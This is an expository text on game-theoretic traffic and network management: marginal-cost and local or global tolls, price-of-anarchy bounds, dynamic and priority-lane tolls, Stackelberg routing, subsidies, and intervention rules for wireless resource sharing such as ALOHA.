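Other tolls can do better. On Braess's network, a toll of half an hour on the shortcut alone keeps everybody off it. Trips fall from two hours to an hour and a half, a factor of 4/3, and nobody pays the toll. With affine delays, no toll can cut the drivers' burden by a larger factor, because at best a toll brings about the optimum without anyone paying. With arbitrary delays, the largest possible factor is half the number of junctions in the network, rounded down.

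A high enough toll closes a road, so tolls can do at least as much as closures. Cole and colleagues proved that tolls can do no more when delays are affine, because every such network has a best set of tolls that leaves each link either free or empty. The proof is by contradiction and starts from the smallest network where this fails. Every link in that network is in use, since removing an unused link would give a smaller exception, so the cost of a trip changes linearly with small changes in any one toll. In the best set of tolls with the smallest sum, lowering a toll slightly must raise the cost of a trip, since otherwise a set with a smaller sum would be equally good. By linearity, raising that toll slightly would then lower the cost, which contradicts the choice of a best set.

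With other delays, a toll can do better than any closure by allowing some use of a road without allowing too much. In an example adapted from Cole and colleagues, 2,000 drivers travel on Braess's network. Each congestible road takes no time with up to 1,500 drivers and one hour with 2,000. Each long road takes one hour with up to 500 drivers and two hours once traffic is slightly above 500. If the shortcut is free, everybody takes it and needs two hours. If the authority closes it, 1,000 drivers take each long road and again need two hours. If the authority instead sets a toll on the shortcut equivalent to one hour of travel, 1,000 drivers take the shortcut and 500 take each of the old routes. The congestible roads then carry 1,500 drivers each and take no time. Drivers on the shortcut pay the toll and arrive at once, while the rest travel for an hour and pay nothing. Everybody's combined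 burden of time and toll is half what it was, even if nobody benefits from the toll revenue.

Finding the best tolls of this kind is as hard as finding the best roads to close, even when delays are affine.

### Drivers who value time differently

A toll equivalent to half an hour of travel time is a different sum of money for different people. Suppose the drivers on Pigou's roads value an hour at anything from €5 to €25, spread evenly over that range. The right toll on the narrow road is then €7.50, the value of half an hour to the median driver. The half of drivers who value an hour at more than €15 will pay it to save half an hour, and the rest will take the other road.

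Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, proved that a single toll per link can lead a mixed population to the optimal routes on a larger network, provided that all drivers travel between the same two points and mind paying tolls at least slightly. This was not obvious, because drivers whom a toll moves off one link may switch to the wrong ones. Earlier researchers had extended marginal-cost tolls to mixed populations by charging each type of driver a different toll on the same road, which requires the authority to know every driver's type.

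In their proof, an authority repeatedly adjusts tolls between zero and a ceiling, raising the toll on any link with more traffic than at the optimum and lowering it on any link with less. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of tolls does not change under this rule. At those tolls, any overloaded link must already be at the ceiling and any underused link must be free. If the ceiling is high enough, drivers would leave the links at the ceiling for the free ones, so every link must carry its optimal traffic.

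Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, extended the result to networks with many different journeys. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos did so in the same year, and Yang and Huang obtained similar results. These proofs use linear programming, which minimises a linear sum under linear constraints and also gives a way to interpret the tolls.

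Suppose the delay on every link e is fixed at its optimal value, d_e(y_e), and a planner assigns drivers to routes to minimise the total money value of their travel time, with at most y_e drivers on each link. The toll on each link is the amount the planner would save if that link's limit rose by one driver. With these tolls, the planner's solution puts every driver on a route with the lowest sum of tolls and travel time, where time is valued at that driver's own rate. Every link with a toll carries exactly y_e drivers.

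It remains to show that the free links are also full. If one were not, all the drivers could travel with no more traffic on any link than at the optimum and less on at least one. Delays do not fall as traffic grows, so if every link takes some time, this flow would have a lower total travel time than the optimum, which is impossible. On Pigou's roads, the planner puts the 500 of the 1,000 drivers who value time most on the narrow road. One more place there would save half an hour for the next driver, who values an hour at €15, so the price is €7.50, as before.

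Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2025) point out in *Are System Optimal Dynamic Flows Implementable by Tolls?* that the argument applies to any flow that cannot be reduced on one link without an increase on another. An authority could therefore also use tolls to keep a route clear for ambulances. If there are finitely many types of driver and the delay functions are convex, a computer can find the tolls quickly. Cole and colleagues showed that a short list of linear inequalities describes all the optimal tolls, so the authority can choose the ones that collect the least money from drivers.

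The optimum in these theorems minimises total hours, counting everyone's equally. If the authority instead weighted each hour by what the driver would pay to save it, the best number of drivers on the narrow road in the example would be about 440, with a toll of about €9.07. This weighting gives more weight to people who can pay more, so choosing between the two objectives is a value judgment.

Tolls can also be less of a burden when drivers differ in how much they mind paying. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes x^p hours with a large p, so that it becomes very quick if a few drivers leave. If all drivers mind paying equally, the toll has to make the narrow road as burdensome as the wide one for everybody, and nobody gains without a refund. If a few mind paying far more than the rest, a tiny toll moves them and costs the others almost nothing. Cole and colleagues worked out exactly which populations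 keep the combined burden of delay and toll within a constant factor of the optimal delay on every network. For example, the factor is 2 for a population in which 10 percent of drivers are more than 100 times as sensitive to tolls as the least sensitive driver, 1 percent are more than 10,000 times as sensitive, and so on without end. Any population with a limit on this sensitivity fails the condition, so the guarantee is not available in practice.

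### What the authority does not know

A toll that is right for one level of traffic can be wrong for another. With 200 drivers in Pigou's network, all of them take the narrow road at the optimum, and the marginal-cost toll is 0.2 hours (twelve minutes). If the authority keeps that toll when there are 1,000 drivers, 800 of them take the narrow road, and total travel time is 840 hours instead of the optimal 750.

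A toll can vary with traffic, so that each driver on a link with current load x pays x · d′(x). At every load, drivers then face both their own delay and the delay they add for others, so the equilibrium is optimal whatever the demand, provided that x · d(x) is convex. The authority has to measure the load and announce the toll in time for drivers to respond. Drivers also pay the toll when the equilibrium would be optimal without it. With 400 drivers on Pigou's roads, for example, everybody takes the narrow road for 24 minutes, which is optimal, but each driver also pays a toll equivalent to another 24 minutes.

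If all delays have the form ax^p + b with the same p, the authority can pay drivers a fixed rebate of p/(p + 1) times b on each link, without measuring the traffic. Their cost is then ax^p + b/(p + 1), which is the full cost (p + 1)ax^p + b divided by p + 1, so routes that cost drivers the same also have equal full costs at any demand. On Pigou's roads, this means paying people the equivalent of half an hour to take the wide road, which has the same effect as a toll of half an hour on the narrow one. With the planners' fourth-power delays, the rebate would be four fifths of the time each road takes when empty. The model assumes that the number of trips is fixed, but in practice people would drive more if they were paid to.

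The authority may also misjudge how much drivers mind paying. Suppose delays are affine, the toll on each link is a · x, and all drivers mind the toll β times as much as the authority assumes. Each acts as if the delay were (1 + β)ax + b. The first step of the proof of the 4/3 bound, applied to these costs, gives

C(x) ≤ the sum over all links of (1 + β)a · x_e · y_e − βa · x_e² + b · y_e,

where x is the equilibrium and y the optimum. If β is at most 1, the right side is at most C(y) + ((1 − β)²/4) · C(x), so the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − (1 − β)²). If β is above 1, choosing the worst x_e on each link gives a bound of (1 + β)²/(4β). Networks with two roads reach both bounds.

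| How much drivers mind the toll, relative to the authority's estimate (β) | Highest price of anarchy with affine delays |
|---|---|
| 0 (they ignore it) | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 2.78 |

By this measure, a toll that is too weak is never worse than no toll, but one more than three times the right strength can be worse. An authority unsure of the right toll should therefore set it on the low side.

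Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, looked for a fixed addition to marginal-cost tolls that would protect bottlenecks when demand grows. They start with the tolls that are optimal at ordinary demand and add a charge on links that the network's layout suggests are vulnerable. The formula counts the roads that meet at either end of a link and subtracts an amount for triangles, which offer a short detour. A link gets a high charge if it joins two junctions where many roads meet and has no such detour. The charge is also scaled by how quickly the link's delay rises with traffic.

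Paul and colleagues tested the charge on models of eight road networks, with between 76 and 2,950 links, raising demand to as much as three times its ordinary level without changing the tolls. In Anaheim, eastern Massachusetts and two districts of Berlin, the charge brought traffic on the bottlenecks 13 to 20 percent closer to the optimal level when the extra demand was aimed at them, and 22 to 29 percent closer when demand rose evenly. In Winnipeg and Barcelona it made little difference to most of these figures, and in Sioux Falls and Chicago the best strength for it was zero. They chose the strength for each network by testing it against the known optimum for one case of higher demand, so an authority would need to simulate such a case too. The charge changed the worst-case total travel time by less than a quarter of a percent on every network, and increased it on some, so it may be worth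 having for its effect on the bottlenecks but not for saving drivers time.

### Traffic that changes over the day

The models so far describe a steady stream of traffic. In the economist William Vickrey's bottleneck model, a road has a fixed travel time and a maximum rate at which cars can leave it, and excess cars wait in a queue. A toll that varies with the time of day can replace the queue.

Suppose a bridge lets 1,000 cars through per hour and 1,000 drivers need to be across by nine o'clock. None can be late, and each minds being an hour early as much as half an hour of queuing. The cars cross between eight and nine. Without a toll, the first driver meets no queue but arrives an hour early. In equilibrium every driver bears the same total burden, so the queue lengthens steadily until the last driver, who arrives exactly on time, has waited half an hour. A toll that rises steadily from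 zero at eight to the equivalent of half an hour of queuing at nine removes the queue, because it makes all crossing times equally attractive without one. Each driver bears the same burden as before, and the authority collects an average of fifteen minutes' worth of queuing per driver, which was previously lost.

Frascaria and Olver proved that such tolls can bring about the optimum in any network of Vickrey queues if all drivers are alike, make the same journey and choose when to leave. Graf and colleagues studied drivers who have fixed departure times and choose only their route, with an authority that can set a different toll on each link at each moment. They showed that tolls can always bring about the optimum if all drivers have the same origin and destination, even if they value time differently, but sometimes cannot if there are several journeys. They constructed a network with five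 journeys on which no tolls lead to an optimal flow, even though all drivers value time equally. By changing the travel times and the traffic, they could make the total travel time under the best tolls arbitrarily many times the optimum.

Tolls cannot produce the better flow because some of its drivers reach their destination, drive on, and come back later. No toll can make a driver do that, since stopping on arrival is quicker and free. Such a loop only wastes time when traffic is steady, but it can help when traffic varies, because the cars that drive on lengthen a queue, which holds other cars back from a later bottleneck until that bottleneck has cleared.

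Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, then characterised all the flows that tolls can produce, optimal or not. They add time to the planner's problem from the previous theorems. They fix the travel times and limit the traffic on each link at every moment, then take the tolls from the prices of the limits. This gives infinitely many limits, and the theory does not guarantee suitable prices in general. If everybody has the same destination, every link takes some time to cross and the traffic ends eventually, they showed that suitable prices exist exactly when no traffic leaves the destination. For several destinations, they have a condition that covers all cases in which suitable prices exist, but no equally simple test.

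### Paying to go first

Compulsory tolls are unpopular, and some operators sell priority instead. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, study a network in which every link offers free and paid service, and paying users go ahead of the others. They assume that each user's delay on a link rises linearly with the number of users ahead.

On Pigou's narrow road, let this individual delay be 2z hours for a driver with a fraction z of all the drivers ahead, so that the average is still x. Suppose a fraction v of the drivers pay a fee worth half an hour and a fraction r do not. Counting the fee, those who pay bear an average of v + 1/2 hours and the others 2v + r, so paying is better exactly when v + r is above 1/2. With fewer than 500 of the 1,000 drivers on the road, nobody pays, trips average under half an hour, and more drivers come over from the wide road.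 With more than 500, everybody pays, delay plus fee averages more than an hour, and drivers leave. The only equilibrium has 500 drivers on the narrow road, all of them paying.

Li and colleagues proved that, on any network with such delays, every equilibrium has the optimal total travel time if the priority fee on each link equals the marginal-cost toll at the optimum. On Pigou's roads, however, everyone on the narrow road buys priority even though it is optional, so nobody gets ahead and drivers pay as much as they would under a compulsory toll.

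Priority is also a weaker instrument than a toll. It cannot keep people off a link that never gets crowded, because nobody there needs to buy priority. A priority fee therefore cannot replicate the half-hour toll on Braess's shortcut, which improved everyone's trip without anyone paying it. The fees must also differ between links. Li and colleagues built networks with many parallel routes of one link, two links, four links and so on, in which any single fee for all links is too high on some routes and too low on others. The price of anarchy can then be arbitrarily close to 4/3, as it can with no fee.

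### Barriers and central routing

An authority that cannot charge money can deliberately slow a road down instead. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, studies parallel links with affine delays, where a designer may increase the delays but must set the rules before knowing the demand. The added delay counts toward the total delay.

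Raising delays smoothly cannot shorten anyone's trip. Some link in use will carry at least as much traffic as before, so it will be at least as slow. At equilibrium all the links in use are equally slow, so no trip gets shorter. A sudden jump in delay avoids this, because the links in use no longer have to be equally slow. Suppose the authority limits Pigou's narrow road to 500 drivers by making the delay infinite beyond that number. Drivers on the wide road would like to switch but cannot, and the outcome is optimal at every level of demand.

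For two parallel links with any affine delays, a rule of this kind guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 5/4. A refined rule raises the delay only to a finite level and only over a certain range of loads, like a speed limit that applies in heavy traffic. It guarantees at most 1.192, and no rule that reacts only to each link's own traffic can guarantee less than 1.191. For any number of parallel links, some rule guarantees a price of anarchy below 4/3. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga leave open whether such rules help in other networks. On a real road, a limit on entry can cause a queue at the barrier. If drivers waited there for half an hour, a trip on either of Pigou's roads would again take an hour.

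The authority may instead control some of the traffic directly, such as a delivery fleet or the cars that follow one navigation service. Researchers call this Stackelberg routing, after a type of game in which one player moves first and the others respond. If the authority controls half the drivers on Pigou's roads and sends them along the wide one, the other half take the narrow one and the average trip is the optimal 45 minutes. If it controls only a quarter, the lowest average it can achieve is about 49 minutes, compared with 60 without control.

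Roughgarden proved that on parallel links, an authority that controls a fraction γ of the traffic can always keep the total travel time within 1/γ times the optimum, however steep the delays. No better guarantee is possible, as an example with two roads shows. Suppose the narrow road takes (x/(1 − γ))^p hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, and p is large. The selfish drivers make it as slow as the wide road wherever the controlled drivers go, but moving slightly more than a fraction γ of the traffic to the wide road would leave the narrow road with almost no delay. Finding the exact best routes for the controlled traffic is NP-hard, but fast algorithms come close.

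The 1/γ guarantee fails on more complicated networks with a single journey, and no useful guarantee is possible with several journeys. The controlled drivers also bear the burden. On Pigou's roads, those sent along the wide road travel for an hour so that the others can arrive in half an hour.

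## Tolls when each user counts

The marginal-cost toll works in a large crowd because all equilibria under it have the same total delay. A finite game can have several equilibria with different total delays. In such a game, the toll makes the optimum an equilibrium, but it may leave bad equilibria in place and can create new ones.

### Why the marginal-cost toll can backfire

When x users share a resource with delay d(x), each of them delays each of the other x − 1 by d(x) − d(x − 1), so the marginal-cost toll is (x − 1) · (d(x) − d(x − 1)). A user's delay and toll together equal x · d(x) − (x − 1) · d(x − 1), which is what that user adds to the total delay. So when a user switches, their own cost and the total delay change by the same amount. No switch can lower the total delay at the optimum, so the optimum is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. But any other outcome where no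 single switch can lower the total delay is also an equilibrium.

The three-user game that reaches the 5/2 bound has such an outcome. Each user chooses between a short option, which uses two resources, and a long option, which uses three. The delay on a resource equals its number of users, so a resource with x users carries a toll of x − 1. If everyone takes the short option, each user is alone on two resources, pays no toll and has a cost of 2. A user who switched alone to the long option would have a cost of 9. If everyone takes the long option, each user is alone on one resource and shares each of the other two with one other user, for a total cost of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 in delay and toll. A user who switched alone to the short option would share one resource with one user and the other with two, for a cost of 3 + 5 = 8.

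So nobody switches, and the total delay stays at 15 instead of 6. The first user to switch would raise it to 16, the second would lower it to 13, and the third would lower it to 6.

The toll also removes the indifference that otherwise lets users move away from this outcome. Each user now prefers the long choice as long as each of the others takes the short one less than an eighth of the time.

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the toll can also create a bad equilibrium where there was none. In its example, two users travel from different starting points to the same destination, and the delay on each road equals the number of users on it. Each user can take a direct road, or a detour of three roads that ends with the other user's direct road. Without tolls, both go direct, for a total delay of 2. If both take the detour, each is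 alone on three roads, so each has a delay of 3 and pays no toll. A user who switched to the direct road would share it and face a delay of 2 plus a toll of 1, which is no better. With the toll, both users taking the detour is therefore an equilibrium, and its total delay of 6 is three times the optimum.

This is the worst case for affine delays, so the price of anarchy is 3 with the marginal-cost toll and 2.5 without it. The proof is short when every delay equals the number of users. Let u be the number of users on a resource at equilibrium and v the number at the optimum. Each user on a resource with u users bears a cost of 2u − 1 there, and one who joined it would bear 2u + 1. Adding up the equilibrium conditions gives

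the sum of u(2u − 1) ≤ the sum of v(2u + 1).

For whole numbers u and v, u² is at most 3v² + u(2u − 1) − v(2u + 1). The right side minus the left is u(u − 1) when v = 0 and (u − 1)(u − 2) when v = 1, neither of which is ever negative, and it is positive for larger v. Summing this over all resources shows that the total delay at equilibrium, the sum of u², is at most three times the sum of v².

Paccagnan and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the results for large crowds. Marginal-cost tolls become optimal if the network stays fixed while the number of users grows and each user's effect shrinks. In the bad examples, a single user always has a significant effect.

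### What the designer has to know

The designer can fix the three-user game simply by replacing the marginal-cost toll with a constant toll of 0.1 on each of the three h resources. The long choice includes two of these resources and the short choice includes one. The long choice was never better than the short one without tolls, so the extra toll makes it always worse. Every user then takes the short choice whatever the others do, and the optimum is the only equilibrium.

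All six resources have the same delay function, so a designer could not tell which to charge by looking at them one at a time. The same small toll on all six would also work in this game, but only because the bad choice includes more resources than the good one.

In other games a uniform toll does harm. Suppose two users can either share one resource or take private routes of two resources each, and every delay again equals the number of users. The total delay is 4 if both share and 3, the optimum, if one of them takes a private route. Without tolls, a user who is sharing is indifferent between staying and switching. With a toll of 0.1 on every resource, delay plus toll is 2.2 on the private route and 2.1 on the shared resource, so both users stay. The designer needs to charge for the shared resource, and can identify it only from the routes available to the users.

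Paccagnan and colleagues call a toll local if it depends only on the delay function of the resource it is charged on, and global if it depends on anything else, such as the other resources or the users' possible choices. Local tolls need less information, and the designer does not have to recalculate them all when a road closes or a driver changes destination.

### The best local tolls

Paccagnan and colleagues find the best local toll with a linear program. Suppose that x users take a resource both at equilibrium and at the optimum, y take it only at equilibrium and z only at the optimum. Let f(k) be the delay plus toll for each user when k users are on the resource. No user gains by switching alone to their optimal choice, so adding up over users and resources gives

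the sum of y · f(x + y) − z · f(x + y + 1) ≤ 0.

The computer then looks for the values f(1), f(2), … and the largest number ρ for which

(x + z) · d(x + z) − ρ · (x + y) · d(x + y) + y · f(x + y) − z · f(x + y + 1) ≥ 0

for every possible combination of x, y and z. If this holds on every resource, adding it up over all of them shows that the optimal total delay is at least ρ times the equilibrium total. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/ρ. Paccagnan and colleagues proved that it is exactly 1/ρ, because the solution also yields games that reach this ratio.

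The designer needs only one such calculation for each power of x in the delay functions. Paccagnan and colleagues proved that if the delay is a weighted sum of powers, the best toll is the sum of the best tolls for those powers, with the same weights. They solved the program for a limited number of users and used a formula to extend the toll to any larger number. For affine delays, solving it for 40 users is enough to make the upper and lower bounds on the price of anarchy agree to six decimal places.

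On a resource whose delay equals its number of users, their solution gives a toll per user of about 1.01 with one user, 1.02 with two, 1.06 with three and 1.19 with four. This toll is almost constant at first, while the marginal-cost toll is zero for a lone user and rises by 1 with each additional one. In the three-user game, their toll raises the cost of the long choice to 8.06 when everyone takes it. A user who switched would have a cost of 7.08, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

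A toll that varies with the load requires the designer to count users continuously. If the toll must be constant, the best price of anarchy for affine delays is 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15, which Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos had already found in 2010. On a resource whose delay equals its number of users, the toll is √3/2, or about 0.87.

The figures for polynomial delays, calculated or collected by Paccagnan and colleagues, are:

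| Highest power in the delay functions | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant local toll | Best load-dependent local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 57.4 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 15 |
| 4 | 268 | 391 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 52 |

For affine delays, a constant toll achieves most of the reduction in the price of anarchy that is possible with tolls. When delays include fourth powers of the load, a constant toll cuts the price of anarchy to a third of what it is without tolls, but a load-dependent toll does considerably better.

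No local toll can bring the price of anarchy below 2.012 for affine delays. When each user needs just one of several identical machines, a local toll is the same on any two machines with the same load, so it cannot make one more attractive than the other. One such game has a price of anarchy of 2.012, and every non-negative local toll leaves its equilibrium and its optimum unchanged.

Like the 5/2 bound, these figures describe worst cases. Hill and colleagues found that users in the very worst games are indifferent between staying and switching. This remains true under local tolls, but slightly milder examples do not depend on it. If the first two roads of each detour in the example with two travellers took 0.9 instead of 1, each detour would take 2.8. Switching would still cost 3, so both users would strictly prefer to stay, even though the total delay would be 2.8 times the optimum.

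### Tolls that use the whole game

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos also designed a constant global toll that lowers the price of anarchy to 2 for affine delays. Vittorio Bilò and Cosimo Vinci later found global tolls for higher powers, and the last column of the table lists the values. Both groups conjectured that their tolls were the best possible. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, proved this for tolls that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time.

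The method starts with a plan that gives each user a probability of taking each of their choices, such as 0.4 for one and 0.6 for another. Let v be the expected number of users on a resource under the plan. If the delay equals the number of users, the best plan minimises the sum of v + v² over all resources. A computer can find it quickly because the sum is convex and the probabilities can be fractions. The term v² would be the total delay if the load were always exactly v, and the extra v allows for random variation in the load. The toll on each resource is then v, or a · v if the delay with x users is ax + b.

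The proof that this toll keeps the total delay within twice the optimum takes only a few lines. Let u be the number of users on each resource at equilibrium. Nobody gains by switching to the choices in the plan, even on average, so

the sum of u(u + v) ≤ the sum of v(u + 1 + v).

The terms u · v cancel, which leaves the sum of u² ≤ the sum of (v + v²). The chosen plan minimizes the right side over all possible plans. The optimum, with y users on each resource, is one of those plans, so the right side is at most the sum of (y + y²). Because y is a whole number, y is at most y², so the total delay is at most 2 times the sum of y².

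In the three-user game, the plan assigns everyone the short choice and the toll is 1 on every resource, which leaves the optimum as the only equilibrium. In the game with the shared resource and private routes, the plan has each user take the shared resource with probability 5/8, and the toll is 1.25 on the shared resource and 0.375 on each private one. If both users take the shared resource, each bears a cost of 3.25, but a private route would cost 2.75, so one of them switches and the users reach the optimum.

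For other delay functions, the toll depends on the load as well as on v. The method requires that the delay d(x) never falls as users join, that x · d(x) is convex, and that all users have the same size. The guarantee holds for pure and mixed equilibria, for users who follow a mediator's advice, and for users who reach an outcome through no-regret learning.

### Why no fast method can do better

Finding the best outcome of a finite game is hard even for a planner who can direct every user. Paccagnan and Gairing's proof uses a small coordination puzzle. Two users share four resources, and the delay on each resource equals the number of users on it. The first user can take resources 1 and 2 or resources 1 and 3, and the second can take 3 and 4 or 2 and 4. Their choices match if the first takes 1 and 2 while the second takes 3 and 4, or the first takes 1 and 3 while the second takes 2 and 4.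 Each resource then has one user, and the total delay is 4. Any other combination puts two users on one resource and none on another, for a total of 6. In larger versions with h users, the total delay when choices fail to match is 2 − 1/h times the total when they match, and this ratio approaches 2 as h grows.

The hard games combine many such puzzles, and each user makes a single decision that determines what they do in several of them. In some of these games, all the users can match in every puzzle. In others, nearly every puzzle ends with no two users matching, whatever the users choose. Telling these two kinds of game apart is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that always came within a factor below 2 of the lowest total delay could tell them apart, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

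When the users fail to match, the load on each resource looks random, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. For a general delay function d, the limit on fast algorithms is therefore the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

(the average of P · d(P)) / (x · d(x)),

where P is a Poisson random number with average x. If d(x) = x, this ratio is 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. For powers 2, 3 and 4, the limits are 5, 15 and 52. These are also the guarantees of the global tolls. If the delay grows exponentially, there is no finite limit, so no fast algorithm can guarantee any factor at all.

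The limit applies to tolls because a computer could simulate the users. If a fast method produced tolls that kept learning users within a factor of 1.9 of the optimum, a program could calculate the tolls, simulate the users for enough rounds and keep the best outcome. This would be a fast algorithm with a factor of about 1.9, which cannot exist unless P = NP. The same reasoning rules out a better guarantee from any other fast method of influencing these users, such as slowing some resources down or advising users on what to choose. A designer who uses the right tolls can therefore guarantee as much as one who assigns everyone's choices with a fast algorithm.

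A factor of 2 is the worst case over all affine delays, and most roads are far from it. If the part of the delay that grows with traffic is at most a share q of a lone user's delay, so that a/(a + b) ≤ q, the factor is 1 + q, or 1.1 when q is 0.1. In the standard road-network models that Paccagnan and Gairing examined, one more vehicle adds so little to the delay that the factor is close to 1.

They leave open whether the limit is as strict when users choose routes on a map. The toll guarantee also holds in such games, but the puzzles use sets of resources that need not form routes, so a better method for maps may exist. The best tolls for users of different sizes are also unknown.

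### Subsidies instead of tolls

A designer can also pay users to take the better choice. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden) compares subsidies with tolls, starting from the fact that multiplying all of a user's costs by the same positive number does not change which choice has the lowest cost. Suppose a toll doubles the cost of a crowded resource and leaves another unchanged. Halving both costs removes the toll from the crowded resource and gives the other a subsidy of half its delay, while the equilibria stay the same.

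Ferguson and colleagues give an example with ten users on Pigou's two roads. The first road takes x/10 hours when x users are on it, and the second always takes one hour. At the optimum, five users take each road and the total is 7.5 hours, compared with 10 hours when everyone takes the first road. If a rule limits any toll or subsidy to half the delay on its road, a subsidy of slightly less than half an hour on the second road leads to the optimum. With six users on the first road, the largest toll allowed raises its cost only to 0.9 hours, so a sixth user still joins it and the total is 7.6 hours. Ferguson and colleagues proved that when tolls and subsidies face the same limit of this kind, the best subsidy always does at least as well as the best toll.

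The advantage can reverse if the designer misjudges how much users care about money. The subsidy of slightly less than half an hour and the equivalent toll, slightly less than x/10 hours on the first link, both lead to the optimum if the designer is right. If users care twice as much as expected, the subsidy makes the second link seem almost free and everyone takes it, so the total is 10 hours again. With the toll, three users stay on the first link and the total is 7.9 hours. If users care half as much as expected, the total is 7.9 hours with the subsidy and 7.6 with the toll.

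Ferguson and colleagues proved the general version of this. If a toll and a subsidy work equally well when the designer knows how users respond to money, the toll works at least as well as the subsidy when the designer knows only a range for that response. They found the same trade-off for large crowds in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021), where tolls of unlimited size can completely remove the effect of differences between users, but subsidies of any size cannot. A high enough toll outweighs everyone's own delay, so all users rank the routes by the toll alone.

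In *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games*, Fotakis, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos studied finite games whose users differ in their sensitivity to tolls. If all users start from the same point, some set of tolls always makes the optimum an equilibrium. But the differences between users can rule out tolls that make every equilibrium optimal, even on parallel links with linear delays.

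## Intervention rules that punish overuse by reducing service

A toll leads users to the optimum only if the designer knows how much they mind paying, and somebody has to collect the money. A network operator can often avoid both problems because it controls the service. For example, Patras and colleagues programmed a Wi-Fi access point to withhold acknowledgements from stations that sent too often.

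### The intervention game

Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications*, describe intervention rules as part of a game. A manager first publishes a rule that sets how a device in the network will respond to each pattern of use it may observe. Knowing the rule, users choose how much to use the resource. The device then measures their use and responds according to the rule. Suppose for now that it measures without error, which game theorists call perfect monitoring.

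A rule sustains a set of choices if those choices are a Nash equilibrium under that rule. An intervention equilibrium is a rule and a set of choices it sustains that together give the manager at least as good a result as any other such pair. The manager typically aims to maximize the users' average payoff. If a rule sustains several sets of choices, the definition assumes that users settle on the one the manager likes best. Park and van der Schaar make this assumption because the manager can recommend those choices when announcing the rule, and no user gains by being the only one to ignore the recommendation.

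Park and van der Schaar distinguish two types of intervention device. A type-1 device uses the resource as users do, for instance by sending its own packets, which crowd the channel. A type-2 device controls how much of each user's traffic gets through.

One of their examples of a type-1 device has the same payoffs as the queue whose users care equally about throughput and delay, so that a user's payoff is their sending rate times the spare capacity. For ten users and a capacity of 1,000 packets per second, the optimum is 50 packets per second each, with a payoff of 50 × 500 = 25,000. Suppose the device sends nine useless packets for every packet by which the users' total exceeds 500. A user who sends x packets more than 50 then takes up 10x of the spare capacity, counting the device's response, and gets

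(50 + x)(500 − 10x) = 25,000 − 10x².

Nobody gains by exceeding 50, so the device never has to send anything. With N users, the device would need to send N − 1 packets for each excess packet.

The device must be strong enough for the threat to work. If it can send at most a packets per second, a user who ignores the rule can get up to ((550 − a)/2)². This is no more than 25,000 only if a is at least 234. The device must be able to fill about 4 percent of the server when there are two users, and nearly half when the group is very large. Park and van der Schaar proved that a weaker device still helps, and that the best result it can sustain improves steadily with its strength until it reaches the required minimum.

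A device with exactly the minimum strength also creates a bad equilibrium. If each of the ten users sends about 70 packets per second, their total is so high that the device floods the server at full strength no matter what any one user does. Each user's best rate is then 70, which gives a payoff of about 4,900, compared with 8,300 without the device. A device that can fill the whole server removes this equilibrium, but not the equilibria in which users send so much that nobody gets any service.

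### The affine rule for ALOHA

Canzian and colleagues designed a gatekeeper for ALOHA, where selfish users would otherwise send in every slot. In their model the receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives. The device measures user k's transmission probability p_k and compares it with a target t_k. If p_k is above the target, the device jams the acknowledgement with probability

r_k (p_k − t_k),

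up to a maximum of 1. At or below the target it does nothing. Park and van der Schaar call a rule of this form affine, because the punishment rises in a straight line.

User k's throughput is now p_k × (1 − r_k(p_k − t_k)), multiplied by the chance that everyone else is silent. User k controls only the first expression, whose slope just above the target is 1 − r_k t_k. If this slope is positive, the user gains by sending a little more than the target. If it is zero or negative, throughput falls further the more the user exceeds the target, because the curve bends downwards. The target is therefore an equilibrium exactly when r_k ≥ 1/t_k for every user.

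For four equal users the target is 1/4, so r must be at least 4. The table shows how often a user would succeed if the others were silent:

| Transmission probability | No rule | r = 2 | r = 4 | Jamming after any excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.255 | 0.2496 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

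With r = 4, a user who sends with probability 3/8 instead of 1/4 loses half the acknowledgements, and the success factor falls from 1/4 to 3/16. With r = 2, the punishment is too weak to deter overuse, and the user gains by moving to 3/8. If all four users do so, the device jams a quarter of their acknowledgements, and each delivers 0.069 packets per slot, compared with 0.105 when all send with probability 1/4.

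The last column shows what Park and van der Schaar call an extreme rule, under which the device punishes any user who deviates alone as harshly as it can. They proved that if any rule can sustain a target under perfect monitoring, the extreme rule can too. It is therefore useful for finding out which targets can be sustained, but it cuts off a user who sends at 0.26 by mistake. Under the affine rule with r = 4, the same mistake lowers the user's payoff by less than a fifth of a percent.

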